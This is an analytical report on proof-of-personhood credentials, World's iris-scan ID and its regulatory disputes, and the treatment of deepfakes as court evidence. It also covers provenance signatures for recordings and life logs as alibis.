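The next findings did concern such systems. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography...*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the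 internet. They didn't name the algorithms. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. After assessing the research Anthropic reported, NIST (2026) also remains confident in those standards and urges organizations to adopt them much faster.

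In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, tried to work out what the companies had broken. The National Security Agency had listed the algorithms that organizations should look for in their systems. The list included all the standard elliptic curves except the larger ones, so Valsorda inferred that the common 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. This is an informed guess, and the agencies have not confirmed it. Elliptic curves do the same job as the powers of 2 in Ana's example, because a calculation with them is easy to do and supposed to be very hard to reverse.

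The list also names pairing-based cryptography, which uses special elliptic curves. Valsorda was writing about internet security in general, but many anonymous credentials and many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use pairings. If his guess is right, the consequences for personhood credentials would depend on their design:

- Where only the proofs rely on a broken curve, an attacker could forge them and invent any number of people. Ana's pseudonyms could still be private, because they come from a hash function.
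- Where the issuer lists public keys based on a broken curve instead of hashes, an attacker could work back from each key to its secret, as if finding the 7 from the 13. With Ana's secret, the attacker could impersonate her and also compute her pseudonym at every service.

Adler and colleagues describe public keys as one option. Updating such a system later wouldn't fully repair it, because anyone could have saved the old list and pseudonyms.

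Moving to NIST's standards would not be enough either. The two that Valsorda recommends are for exchanging keys and signing messages, and they don't provide zero-knowledge proofs. Designers could use proofs that rely only on hash functions, but these tend to be larger. In July, before the latest disclosures, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI was getting good at codebreaking at the right time, just as the world was choosing new algorithms, so weak candidates could fail before anyone depended on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers use. There is no sign of that so far, but a credential meant to last for decades should be easy to move to different mathematics.

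### Would one identity per person end pseudonymity?

Buterin argues that people could lose privacy even if the mathematics holds and nobody steals or rents a credential, because the credential limit itself causes the problem. An average person can get about five Google accounts today. A teacher can discuss her job on a social network under her own name and her illness under another. If the network allows each person only one account, she has to choose, however well the proofs hide her legal identity. Buterin expects most services to set this limit because it is convenient and suits their business interests.

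The credential also makes it easier to force people to reveal all their accounts. An official who demands a list of the teacher's accounts today can't be sure the list is complete. If he can make her hand over s, he can compute her pseudonym at any service and look for it. Buterin points out that the US government was already starting to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that an employer could make a similar demand. One remedy is to make each pseudonym depend on a second secret held by the service, so that the teacher can't prove which account is hers without the service's help. But an official could pressure the service too, and the scheme stops working if the service shuts down.

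Allowing everyone five identities wouldn't solve this, because an official who knew the number could demand all five. People also need spares because pseudonyms are easily exposed. AI can match accounts by their wording, topics and posting times. Thirty-three independent yes-or-no facts are enough to single out anyone on Earth, as 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Buterin has protected some of his anonymous writing by composing it in another language and translating it with an AI model running on his computer.

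Services could charge for accounts instead of verifying identity. The forum Something Awful charged $10, which people lost if it banned them. But a flat fee gives wealthy users too much influence. Buterin compares two users of a voting system, one with ten times the resources of the other. The richer user can buy ten times as many votes and, having ten times as much at stake, benefits ten times as much from each one, so the total benefit is 100 times as large.

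In general, N identities bring a benefit of N², and Buterin concludes that they should also cost N². If the first identity costs $1, five cost $25 and 1,000 cost $1 million, compared with $1,000 at a flat rate. This pricing would let an ordinary person have a few pseudonyms but make a large number too expensive for a bot operator.

This ideal has two problems. To charge a buyer more for each extra identity, the seller has to know which identities the buyer already has, but unlinkable pseudonyms are meant to hide this. An operator could also recruit 1,000 people to buy one identity each, for $1,000 plus whatever the recruits charge.

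Buterin admits that the ideal is hard to achieve and proposes plural identity, in which no single issuer dominates, as the closest realistic option. In one form, people vouch for each other, as in the project Circles. In the other, services accept several kinds of login or ID, as most do today. Each additional kind takes more effort to get, which discourages bot operators, and an official can't know how many a person has. Someone who can't pass an iris scan because of an eye injury can use a passport instead. But these advantages disappear if one kind of ID becomes so common that services accept nothing else.

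Adler and colleagues' article already contained the best reply to Buterin. They too reject a system with a single issuer and one credential per person, and they want several issuers so that people have a choice. A service that accepts three issuers might end up giving someone three accounts, and it could also allow three unlinked accounts per credential, so the teacher could keep her second name.

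Adler and colleagues want to limit the total number of credentials each person can have, so that services can contain abuse. Buterin wants nobody to know the limit, because an official could use it too. The better choice depends on the service. A social network can still work if some people have four accounts and others have two, so an unknown limit would do it little harm. In an election, though, a second identity would give someone a second vote. Buterin thinks some forms of online governance could do without a strict limit, but a public election could hardly give extra votes to people who hold more kinds of ID.

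Buterin is more conciliatory toward World than Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks...* suggested by presenting his post partly as a quarrel. He thanks members of World's team for discussing the subject with him, and he hopes one-per-person systems will provide the first members of networks in which people vouch for each other.

### Studies with users

These designs help only if people can use them without revealing more than they need to. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study that shares its main title with Adler and colleagues' article, draws on interviews about the idea with 23 people from the United States, Britain and the EU. Of these, 65% had a technology background, 87% had a bachelor's degree, and all already used services that made them verify their personhood. Interviewing this group is useful for finding flaws in a design, but not for learning how a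 refugee or a retired person with an old phone would cope.

*Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) is larger and tests actual choices. Its 1,024 participants, in five languages, first read how the EU's planned digital wallet is meant to work. They then saw websites that asked for particular credentials, sometimes stating why, and decided whether to share them. An on-screen assistant gave some participants expert recommendations, others the opinions of fellow users, and others both.

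This is worth testing because a wallet that can prove a single fact doesn't stop a website from asking for more. Adler and colleagues warn that a dishonest service might tell people to upload a photo of their ID to "re-authenticate" a credential that never required one. They also expect some companies to steer users toward easier but less private ways to log in. Still, the participants, who were paid about $6.70 for 25 minutes, were dealing with an imaginary website and had no account to lose. Refusing is harder when a person needs a real website for work.

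## What happened when iris scans were used as proof of personhood?

World, formerly called Worldcoin, is the main real-world test of proof of personhood. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the entrepreneur Alex Blania founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, in 2019. Since 2023 the project has scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and given each person a digital credential, the World ID. It also offered them its own cryptocurrency, WLD. About 18 million people had enrolled by April 2026, but regulators in several countries have ordered the project to stop scanning or delete data.

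### From an eye to a code

The Orb is a white sphere about the size of a volleyball. It photographs a person's face and irises in high resolution, partly in infrared light. According to Fortune (2026), software turns the texture of the irises into a string of 12,800 digits, called the iris code, within seconds. The company doesn't ask for a name or an email address.

Two photographs of the same eye rarely produce exactly the same code, because the light and angle vary. Iris recognition therefore typically uses codes of zeros and ones and counts how many digits differ. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their digits, while codes from the same eye differ in far fewer. World compares a newcomer's code with every earlier one and issues a World ID only if none is close enough to count as a match. The newcomer can then prove she is enrolled without showing anyone the code, much as Ana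 did.

World can't delete the codes after each scan, because it needs them to check the next person. Until May 2024 it stored them as plain text in a database, and the Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded it for this. World had argued that a hacker couldn't connect a code to a person, since only the Orb took good enough pictures and the algorithm was secret. That argument is weaker now that the company has published the Orb's hardware design.

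World now splits the codes using secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. In a simplified example, the system splits the digit 7 into 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17, and gives one number to each of three parties. Only the last digit of the total counts, and the split is random, so no party can work out the 7 from its own number.

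Suppose the parties now have to multiply the secret, 7, by 3. Each multiplies its own number by 3, giving 12, 27 and 12, which add up to 51. The last digit is 1, the same as in 7 × 3 = 21, and nobody has reconstructed the 7. World's system uses more elaborate calculations of this kind to compare whole iris codes.

The parties could still recover the codes by pooling their pieces, so it matters who they are. BayLDA's decision mentions contracts with two companies, Tools for Humanity and a subsidiary of the Worldcoin Foundation. The contracts included a penalty for merging the pieces, but both companies belonged to the project. The next version used three parties, according to the security firm Least Authority's audit *World* (2024). According to Biometric Update, neither Tools for Humanity nor the foundation runs any of the computers in the latest version, and the computers output only whether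 there was a match. This is an improvement, though users still have to trust that the outside parties won't pool their pieces.

The Orb sends encrypted copies of its images to the user's phone and then deletes its own copies. World says this gives people control over their biometric data. Spain's data protection agency questioned this in its *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning to the company, because users seem to be able to access the data only through the company's app.

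### False matches in a growing crowd

Let f be the chance that the system mistakes one person's irises for another's, and N the number of people already enrolled. The system compares a newcomer's irises with all N enrolled people's and wrongly refuses her if any comparison produces a false match. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which is about N × f while it is small. For illustration, the table assumes that f is one in a billion, which is not World's measured error rate.

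| People already enrolled | Chance of wrongly refusing a newcomer |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 20 million | 2% |
| 100 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 8 billion | More than 99.9% |

A system with this error rate would wrongly turn away about 200,000 honest people by the time it had 20 million members. It would work tolerably at World's present size but fail at the size World hopes to reach. With a billion people enrolled, keeping a newcomer's risk of being wrongly turned away under 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion.

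NIST allows one false match in 10,000 in remote identity checks. That rate may be good enough for comparing a woman's selfie with her own license, but in a search through 20 million people, she would match about 2,000 strangers.

A system can greatly reduce false matches by requiring both eyes to match. If each eye falsely matched once in a million comparisons, and these errors were independent, both would falsely match only once in a trillion. But requiring both also makes cheating easier, because someone who wants a second World ID has to spoil the match for only one eye.

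A person whom the system wrongly refuses may find it hard to appeal, because the system keeps members from being identified. If the computers report only that her code matches another member's, nobody can look up that member and see that it isn't her.

### Payment for scans

Kenya's High Court ordered the project in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected there. The court found that the project had obtained people's consent by offering them WLD tokens, according to Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*. That October, the Philippine privacy commission also called the tokens "undue influence" and ordered the company to stop. World planned to appeal, according to Biometric Update. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had ordered the project to stop scanning in May 2024 because collecting images of faces and irises was "unnecessary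 and excessive".

Spain's data protection agency imposed a temporary ban in March 2024, and a court upheld it within days. According to the law firm Letslaw, the agency said that the company gave people too little information, collected data from minors and didn't let users withdraw their consent. In June 2024 the company made a binding commitment to stay closed in Spain.

Tools for Humanity planned to reopen in Barcelona in February 2026, offering benefits such as digital subscriptions instead of tokens. Spain's data protection agency sent the company a warning on February 13, and the company postponed the launch, as MLex reported in *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). The agency warned that the plans might break the law but did not find that they did. In its view, the company had not settled whether scanning irises was necessary and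 proportionate, or whether a method without biometrics would be enough. The agency also found that the company's privacy policies did not explain the legal basis for processing biometric data or how users could exercise their rights.

Replacing tokens with subscriptions may not solve the problem, since a free subscription is also a reward for being scanned. But if World can't pay people to enroll, it has more incentive to give them another reason, by finding websites and employers that will ask for a World ID.

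### The right to be forgotten by the Orb

The dispute in Bavaria is about deleting data. In December 2024 the state's data protection authority, BayLDA, ordered World to erase the iris codes and pieces of split codes it had collected through its European subsidiary. The authority also required World to get explicit consent for any further use and to give people a way to have their data erased. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, said many parents in Portugal and Spain were asking for erasure, according to DL News.

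After Spain's ban, the company had announced changes that included an option to delete iris codes. It told BayLDA that letting people delete their codes had already made World ID less useful, and that relying on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of the system. The company has a point, because if a forum bans Ben, he could have his code erased, visit an Orb again and return with a new World ID. Making him wait a year before enrolling again wouldn't solve this, because the system would have to keep a record of his irises to enforce the delay.

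This conflict affects any proof-of-personhood scheme that relies on an unchanging part of the body. To strictly limit each person to one credential, the scheme must keep a record of everyone who has enrolled, including people who want to leave. A list of used passport numbers also enforces the limit, but without revealing anything about anyone's body.

World argues that the codes aren't personal data because they aren't linked to names. After the decision, it said that it no longer had the codes and couldn't retrieve one for a particular person. It also said that the decision showed the need for a clear European definition of anonymization. The Spanish agency, however, noted in 2026 that the system uses a code to verify that somebody is unique and hasn't registered before, which would seem to make the code biometric data. That seems the better reading, because a system that can recognize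 a returning person's eyes has kept information about that person, even if it doesn't have their name.

World has appealed BayLDA's decision, and the orders become binding only when the decision is final. If World ignored the orders after that, it would owe €50,000 for each of the main ones, a small amount for a company valued at $2.5 billion. The authority could also impose further fines.

### Enrollment and the move into business

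World had verified nearly 13 million people by August 2025, according to *A look at World, the first-ever human verification brand* (Beer, 2025). By the end of September it had verified 16.9 million, according to Eightco (2025), which invests in WLD and so benefits from good news about it. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the number at about 17.9 million in April 2026.

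If these figures are right, World added about 4 million people in under two months and then only 1 million in more than six months. Growth slowed at about the time of the Philippine order, which may be part of the explanation, but the totals don't show where people enrolled. World is far from its goal of scanning a billion people, as Gil (2026) notes in *Layoffs Reportedly Hit Sam Altman's Creepy Eyeball-Scanning Startup*. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* includes a claim that World has 450 million users, but that figure can't refer to people with verified irises.

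In June 2026 the company laid off staff and turned to business customers. It plans to charge apps for checking World IDs, keep the service free for users and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Altman and Blania had once hoped to use the ID for universal basic income, but the new strategy doesn't mention it. The strategy emphasizes AI agents, for which the company had introduced AgentKit in March. AgentKit lets a website check that a verified human is behind an agent.

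Many of World's partnerships began as plans or trials. In April, DocuSign was testing World ID for digital signatures, and Tinder was extending a Japanese pilot to the United States. Zoom planned to add World ID to video calls and made it available to business customers in October. World also launched a package for banks that month but named no bank as a customer.

Torpey reports that Bain Capital and Pantera Capital, two of the first firms to help develop the Zoom service, have also bought WLD, directly or through a crypto arm. They may well want protection from deepfakes, but they also gain if World succeeds, so their participation is weak evidence of independent demand. The reports name partners but don't give the number of employees or customers who regularly use World ID, which would be better evidence.

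World lets companies accept a selfie check as a weaker alternative to verification with the Orb. But ordinary face matching makes far too many errors to find duplicates among millions of people, and selfie checks are vulnerable to injected deepfakes. A forum that accepts selfie checks therefore shouldn't assume that each World ID belongs to a different person.

### Human badges on Zoom

On Zoom, World compares the picture the Orb took of a participant's face with a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge on the person's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend this to 30 days. With a longer period, someone who takes over a colleague's Zoom account might also get the badge.

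World advertises the service with the Arup case. A badge could have helped the employee there if its absence had made her suspicious. But Arup only needed to know that the person on the screen was its chief financial officer, not that he was unique among millions of people, and it could have compared his face with a photograph it already had.

The Spanish agency similarly said that confirming one person's identity locally can be less intrusive than searching for them among everyone enrolled. World's most distinctive feature, the search for duplicates, is more useful for sharing out scarce things, such as the tickets that the band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve for verified humans on its 2027 tour. The Orb does have one advantage at work, because its picture comes from a camera the company controls and is probably harder to fake than an uploaded selfie.

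World offers to install Orbs in clients' offices so that employees can enroll there. According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), companies can reserve the check for sensitive calls, which would limit the pressure on everyone else. But if most people in a meeting have a badge, anyone without one may look suspicious. An employee in that position may be no freer to refuse the scan than someone who was offered tokens for it.

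### Altman's two companies

OpenAI released Sora 2, an app for making AI videos, in September 2025, and realistic fakes of Altman soon filled its feed. Torpey objects that one of Altman's companies makes fake video easier to produce while the other sells a way to prove that someone is real. Fortune (2025) also noted that World is meant to counter bots and deepfakes, including those made with OpenAI's tools.

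Tiago Sada, World's chief product officer, told Fortune that people understand "you don't have to give Sam or any of us your photo". He added, "Everything is open source and auditable." His reply addresses concerns about the data, but not the complaint about incentives. World ID becomes more valuable as deepfakes get worse, regardless of what it does with people's photographs. But many companies make tools for producing deepfakes, so the demand for protection would exist without OpenAI. Altman's involvement in both OpenAI and World is a good reason to examine World's claims closely, but it doesn't show that they are false.

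The word "everything" also goes further than the company's own description. In 2024 World told BayLDA that its algorithm for making iris codes was proprietary, and the text the Spanish agency quoted in 2026 says "much" of the process and code is open source. Publishing more would help outsiders find mistakes, but the code still wouldn't show them whether the parties holding pieces of people's iris codes had secretly combined them.

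## How can a recording be shown to be real, and what does its maker reveal?

World's badge can be used to verify a person during a live call, but someone shown a video afterwards has to decide whether the events in it happened. How much the video should count depends on how often such videos show innocent people.

### What a video is worth once fakes are cheap

Suppose that 1,000 people are under suspicion and 10 of them are guilty. When fakes are hard to make, incriminating videos turn up for half of the guilty people and one in 1,000 of the innocent, so a video is 500 times more likely to exist if the person is guilty. The videos then show five guilty people and about one innocent person, which means that someone shown in a video has about an 83% chance of being guilty.

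Now suppose fakes become so easy to make that one in ten innocent people appears in such a video. A guilty person is then only five times as likely as an innocent one to appear in a video. The videos show the same five guilty people, but also 99 innocent ones, so the chance that a person shown in one is guilty is about 5%.

Fakes that are easy to make therefore weaken false accusations as well as true ones. Once observers account for how common fakes are, they put the chance that a framed person is guilty at 5% instead of 83%. The five guilty people benefit just as much, an effect known as the liar's dividend, and their victims can no longer rely on genuine evidence. Framed people are in most danger while fakes are already common but observers still trust video as much as they used to. An employer who hadn't adjusted would treat all 104 people as probably guilty.

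The law professor Ed Cheng expects jurors to adjust to deepfakes and concludes that courts need no new rule on them, according to papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its May meeting. The committee drafts evidence rules for the US federal courts. Its reporter, Daniel Capra of Fordham University, replied that deepfakes could fool jurors for a long time before they adjusted. He also asked why courts should stop distinguishing real videos from fake ones. His objection seems right, because the 5% is an average, and evidence about a particular video can justify a much higher or lower figure.

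### What American courts require

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, someone who offers a video needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what they claim. A witness who was there can usually provide that evidence. The jury then decides whether to believe it.

A paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) points out that this arrangement assumes people can tell real media from synthetic media, or at least know when they can't. That is doubtful for voices, since listeners often mistake a clone for the real speaker. Yet in 2026 a federal court in Virginia accepted a disputed phone recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice recognized it. Capra thought this was too little proof once someone had raised the possibility of a deepfake.

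His committee has drafted a stricter procedure, Rule 901(c), with two steps:

1. The person who calls an item a deepfake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that somebody fabricated it with generative AI. Merely saying so isn't enough.
2. If they succeed, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The word of a witness would not ordinarily suffice.

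The first step limits the liar's dividend, and the second makes it harder to show a jury a convincing fake. The draft would also require notice before trial, so the other side has time to respond.

The main privacy question is what counts as evidence at the first step. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Capra proposed a list in September 2026 of eight facts that could support a challenge. They include missing metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the account of who has held it. Brinsa, a commentator on AI, notes that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. A woman who removes the location from a video for her own safety might therefore give her opponent a reason to argue that it is fake. The list is only a proposal, and missing metadata might not be enough on its own to support a challenge.

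Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone knows came from AI, such as a program's judgment that two faces match. If no expert testifies about the program, its output would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion. The rule could plausibly apply to a deepfake detector's estimate that a video has an 86% chance of being fake. The latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works.

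Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee again decided to keep 901(c) in reserve, because courts had seen few deepfakes, and to seek more advice on both drafts, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026). Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above it sent 707 back for more study in June. Even before that, 707 was more than three years from taking effect, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates.

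On October 15, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she did not believe there would be a scientific way to detect AI images in the future. Her job includes work on provenance, the main alternative to detection, so she has both relevant knowledge and an interest in this conclusion. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* nonetheless describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Ontario is moving faster and expected to have the text of its civil court rules on deepfakes in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

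### What has happened in court

Riana Pfefferkorn wrote in August 2025 that attempts to pass off deepfakes as evidence seemed rare and easy to expose. The best later evidence that they are rare comes from a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. Of the 931 judges who responded, only 15 had seen someone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and 10 of those had seen it only once. The group is small, but 10 of the 15 thought the rules did not need changing, while 55% of the judges without such experience wanted a change.

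The survey counted challenges, so it missed every fake that nobody questioned. It also covered only federal courts, while family disputes and most restraining orders go to state courts. Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana, said his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country. He thinks a judge would sign the restraining order "every single time". Any evidence rule is hard to apply to an emergency order, because the accused person may not be there to object.

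A few weeks after Pfefferkorn wrote, a California judge caught a deepfake in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute. The plaintiffs had submitted videos of a supposed witness who spoke in a monotone and whose mouth didn't match her words. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 had recorded one video, but the plaintiffs' account required an iPhone 15 or newer. The judge threw out the whole case as punishment. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, money and expertise to examine them. Capra called the fake "one of the worst deepfakes ever", so the case is weak evidence that courts can catch good ones.

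In a more worrying case in Texas, an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later dropped the charges without giving a reason, and the details came out only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice in January 2026. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that the informant used AI. Still, the case shows that fabricated evidence can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it in court.

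People have also claimed in court that incriminating recordings were fake, mostly without success. An Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse said that a video of the act might be a deepfake. The judges found nothing to support this and upheld the use of the video, although the man had been free to argue the point to the jury. In Nevada, a man suing over a fight with casino security pointed to a jolt in the surveillance footage as a sign of tampering. The police submitted a sworn statement, the casino's owner submitted a forensic report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. An ordinary person defending a genuine video might not be able to afford a forensic report.

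The exception was New York's highest court, which ruled 4–3 in February 2026 against the use of videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority said that deepfakes often start from real images of real places. It was also concerned that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. Judge Singas, dissenting, complained that the majority would demand expert testimony "whenever a litigant cries 'deepfake'". If the videos were real, the court excluded direct evidence of child abuse because they might have been faked, though nobody had shown that this was likely.

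More than a year after Pfefferkorn found that the feared flood of fakes had not come, it still has not reached the federal courts, as far as their judges can tell. Her view that fakes are easy to expose looks weaker. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ChatGPT failed to recognize 92.5% of videos made with OpenAI's own Sora after the testers removed the watermarks. Chatbots are not forensic tools, but specialized detectors also lose accuracy on compressed or reposted files and on fakes made with unfamiliar methods.

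Lars Daniel, a digital forensics expert, prefers to authenticate a picture by examining the phone that took it. He checks whether the picture is consistent with the thousands of others in the camera roll and with the phone's GPS data and network logs. This provides good evidence, but the owner has to let a stranger look through much of their private life. A record attached to the picture file could reveal far less.

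### How a provenance record works

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states how it was made and edited. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose records are also known as Content Credentials. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined this or related efforts. Suppose a bystander films a policeman hitting a man, using a phone that supports the standard:

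1. The phone computes a hash of the video, which changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It adds statements such as the time and the type of device, and signs everything with a secret key stored in its hardware.
3. It attaches a certificate in which the manufacturer, or another trusted body, confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.
4. If the bystander crops the video, the editing program adds a new signed record that lists the change and refers back to the original.
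5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures and certificates.

If someone replaces the policeman's face without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. A forger can publish the altered video without the record, but can't make a new record that appears to come from the phone unless they get its key or find a way to make the phone sign the forgery.

In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a user showed that its multiple-exposure mode could sign an image from another camera. A forger can also use a phone to film a deepfake playing on a good screen, and the phone will correctly sign the result as a video it captured. A valid signature therefore shows that a file hasn't changed since a trusted device signed it, but not whether the scene was real or what happened before the recording began.

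### What a missing record proves

Most real videos still have no provenance record, so the absence of one proves almost nothing. That would change if records became common. Suppose that half of the disputed videos are fake, and that no fake has a valid record:

| Real videos with a record | Chance that a video without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 95% | 95% |

Unraveling also applies to files. As other people buy new phones, a bystander's video from an old phone that can't sign loses credibility, even though she has done nothing differently. The same happens to someone who removes the record to hide when or where they filmed. Apps can also strip records when people upload or forward a file, often without their knowledge.

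The table does not apply when an observer knows why a record is missing. If the bystander's phone is too old to sign her video, the missing signature doesn't indicate whether the video is real. But to rely on this explanation, she may have to say which phone she used, and perhaps hand it over.

### Does a signature have to identify anyone?

The viewer in the example needs to know that a genuine camera signed the video, but not whose camera it was. C2PA's standard doesn't require the photographer's name but allows it. A reporter may want credit, while someone filming the police may want to stay anonymous.

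Leaving out the name doesn't keep the person filming anonymous if their phone signs everything with the same key. A bystander who films a policeman may also have posted holiday photos under her own name, and anybody who compared the certificates could see that the photos and the video came from the same phone.

One way to protect camera owners' privacy is to give thousands of cameras the same key, so that the key doesn't single out any one owner. But if a thief extracts the key from one camera, the manufacturer has to cancel it for all of them.

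Google chose single-use certificates for the Pixel 10, a phone it released in August 2025. The phone signs each photo with a new key that has its own certificate, so nothing in the certificates connects two photos from the same phone. To get certificates, the phone uses its security hardware to prove to Google that it is genuine and running the proper software, without giving the owner's name. Google issues the certificates, so it might still be able to link requests by their internet address. It says it doesn't log such information, but users can't check this.

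This privacy has drawbacks, as it does with personhood credentials. If someone hacks a Pixel and makes it sign fakes, viewers who spot one fake can't use its certificate to find the others. An honest photographer also can't use the certificates alone to show that two pictures came from the same phone.

Cryptographers have gone further and used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a published picture is a cropped or shrunken version of a signed original, without disclosing the original. The bystander could then cut out a friend's face and still prove where the rest came from. But no certificate can hide what the picture itself reveals, such as the view from a particular window.

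The person who filmed a video may also lose her anonymity if the case goes to court. A signature can help show that the video is authentic, but lawyers may still ask who filmed it, what happened before the recording began and whether anyone staged it. Cheng expects that, as fakes improve, trust in a recording will depend more on the witness who presents it. A newspaper can protect a source while checking a signed video, but a prosecutor may need her to testify.

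### Who gets to leave the record off

WITNESS, a human rights group that helps people use video to document abuses, has been warning about these systems since 2019. It fears that governments could use provenance data to find people who film the police or the army, and that audiences will dismiss videos from people who can't afford a new phone or can't safely keep the record. WITNESS wants people to be able to choose what they disclose, and records to describe how a file was made instead of who made it. Single-use certificates largely meet the second demand, but they don't stop a government from ordering manufacturers to add the owner's identity.

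In October 2025, California passed a fairly restrained law that requires makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices to offer users a hidden record in the content they capture. The requirement applies, as far as is technically feasible, to devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028. The record has to give the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time and date, but not the owner's name or the location. Devices must include the record by default, but users can choose to leave it out.

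Most people leave default settings alone, so this could eventually move California toward the bottom row of the table. Older devices will remain in use for years, which should slow the change. From January 2027, large platforms will also have to stop knowingly stripping provenance data. Honest users will lose fewer records by accident, and anyone who removes one on purpose will find it harder to blame the platform.

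## Would people record their lives to prove what they did not do?

A signed provenance record helps someone who has filmed a real event, but a person framed by a deepfake usually has no recording to sign, because the event never happened. They need evidence of what they were doing instead. In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron predicted that companies would sell life logs to provide it. Eight years later, people can buy devices that listen all day, but the makers promote them as memory aids or companions, and there is little sign that anyone buys one for an alibi.

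### The prediction

Chesney and Citron expected that if fakes outpaced both detection and the law, a company would combine wearable sensors, encryption and a blockchain (a shared database that nobody can easily change). Customers would pay the company to track their movements, surroundings and perhaps conversations, and to certify an alibi when a fake appeared. The company would also need arrangements with social media platforms, because an alibi may come too late if the fake has already spread.

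Chesney and Citron thought politicians, celebrities and other people with fragile reputations would buy the service first. Few others might want to give up so much privacy, but employers could require some staff to use the service some of the time, both to clear them of false accusations and to catch them breaking the rules. Chesney and Citron compared this with the cameras that police forces put first in their cars and then on their officers.

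They urged caution, partly because unraveling could push reluctant people into keeping a log. Refusing wouldn't preserve much privacy, because the people who refused would still appear in other people's logs. If 5% of people wear a recorder and someone talks to 20 people a day, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is recording is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If 20% wear one, the chance is almost 99%.

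The company might be tempted to sell its extraordinary record of human behavior or use it for marketing. Kristen Eichensehr, who reviewed the draft for Jotwell in 2018, added that hackers would have good reason to steal the logs or tamper with them. By changing a log, a hacker could destroy a customer's alibi or give a criminal a false one.

The police would want the data as well. Chesney and Citron acknowledged that logs could help catch the guilty and spare innocent people a mistaken prosecution. But investigators would also come across unrelated offenses, and embarrassing facts that involve no crime but give them leverage over someone. Chesney and Citron left open whether widespread life logging would do more good than harm, but thought that good laws on access to the logs would make a net benefit more likely.

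The idea is older than deepfakes. In *Life Recorder*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) recalled predicting in 2006 that companies would sell life recorders as protection against attackers. He expected the first users to be people with fewer rights, such as children, soldiers, prisoners and confused elderly people. A BBC News essay (2009) asked whether not wearing a life recorder would count as evidence of wrongdoing, since prosecutors already drew that conclusion when a suspect had left his phone at home. If employers do make staff wear trackers, those employees, like Schneier's soldiers, will have less choice about being recorded than a senator who buys the service for herself.

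### What an alibi has to prove

Suppose a deepfake shows a man smashing a shop window at 9 p.m. on a Tuesday, when he was really at home with a life log running. The log has to meet four conditions to clear him:

| The log has to show that | Can signatures and timestamps show it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the data | Yes, if the device's key is safe |
| The data date from Tuesday evening | Yes, to within minutes |
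| The man was there, and not just his device | No |
| He left nothing out | They can reveal a gap, but not the reason for it |

To establish the time, the device can send a hash of the latest data to an independent timestamping service every few minutes. The hash doesn't disclose the data. If the man later produces the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file already existed on Tuesday evening. To show that the file isn't older than that, the device can add something nobody could have predicted, such as a random number a public service had just released.

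A log of his life is good evidence for an innocent man because he committed to its contents before he knew about the accusation. Somebody who plans a crime can prepare a false record, for example by leaving his phone at home or adding a generated video to the log. A log should therefore be more convincing when the alleged crime was sudden.

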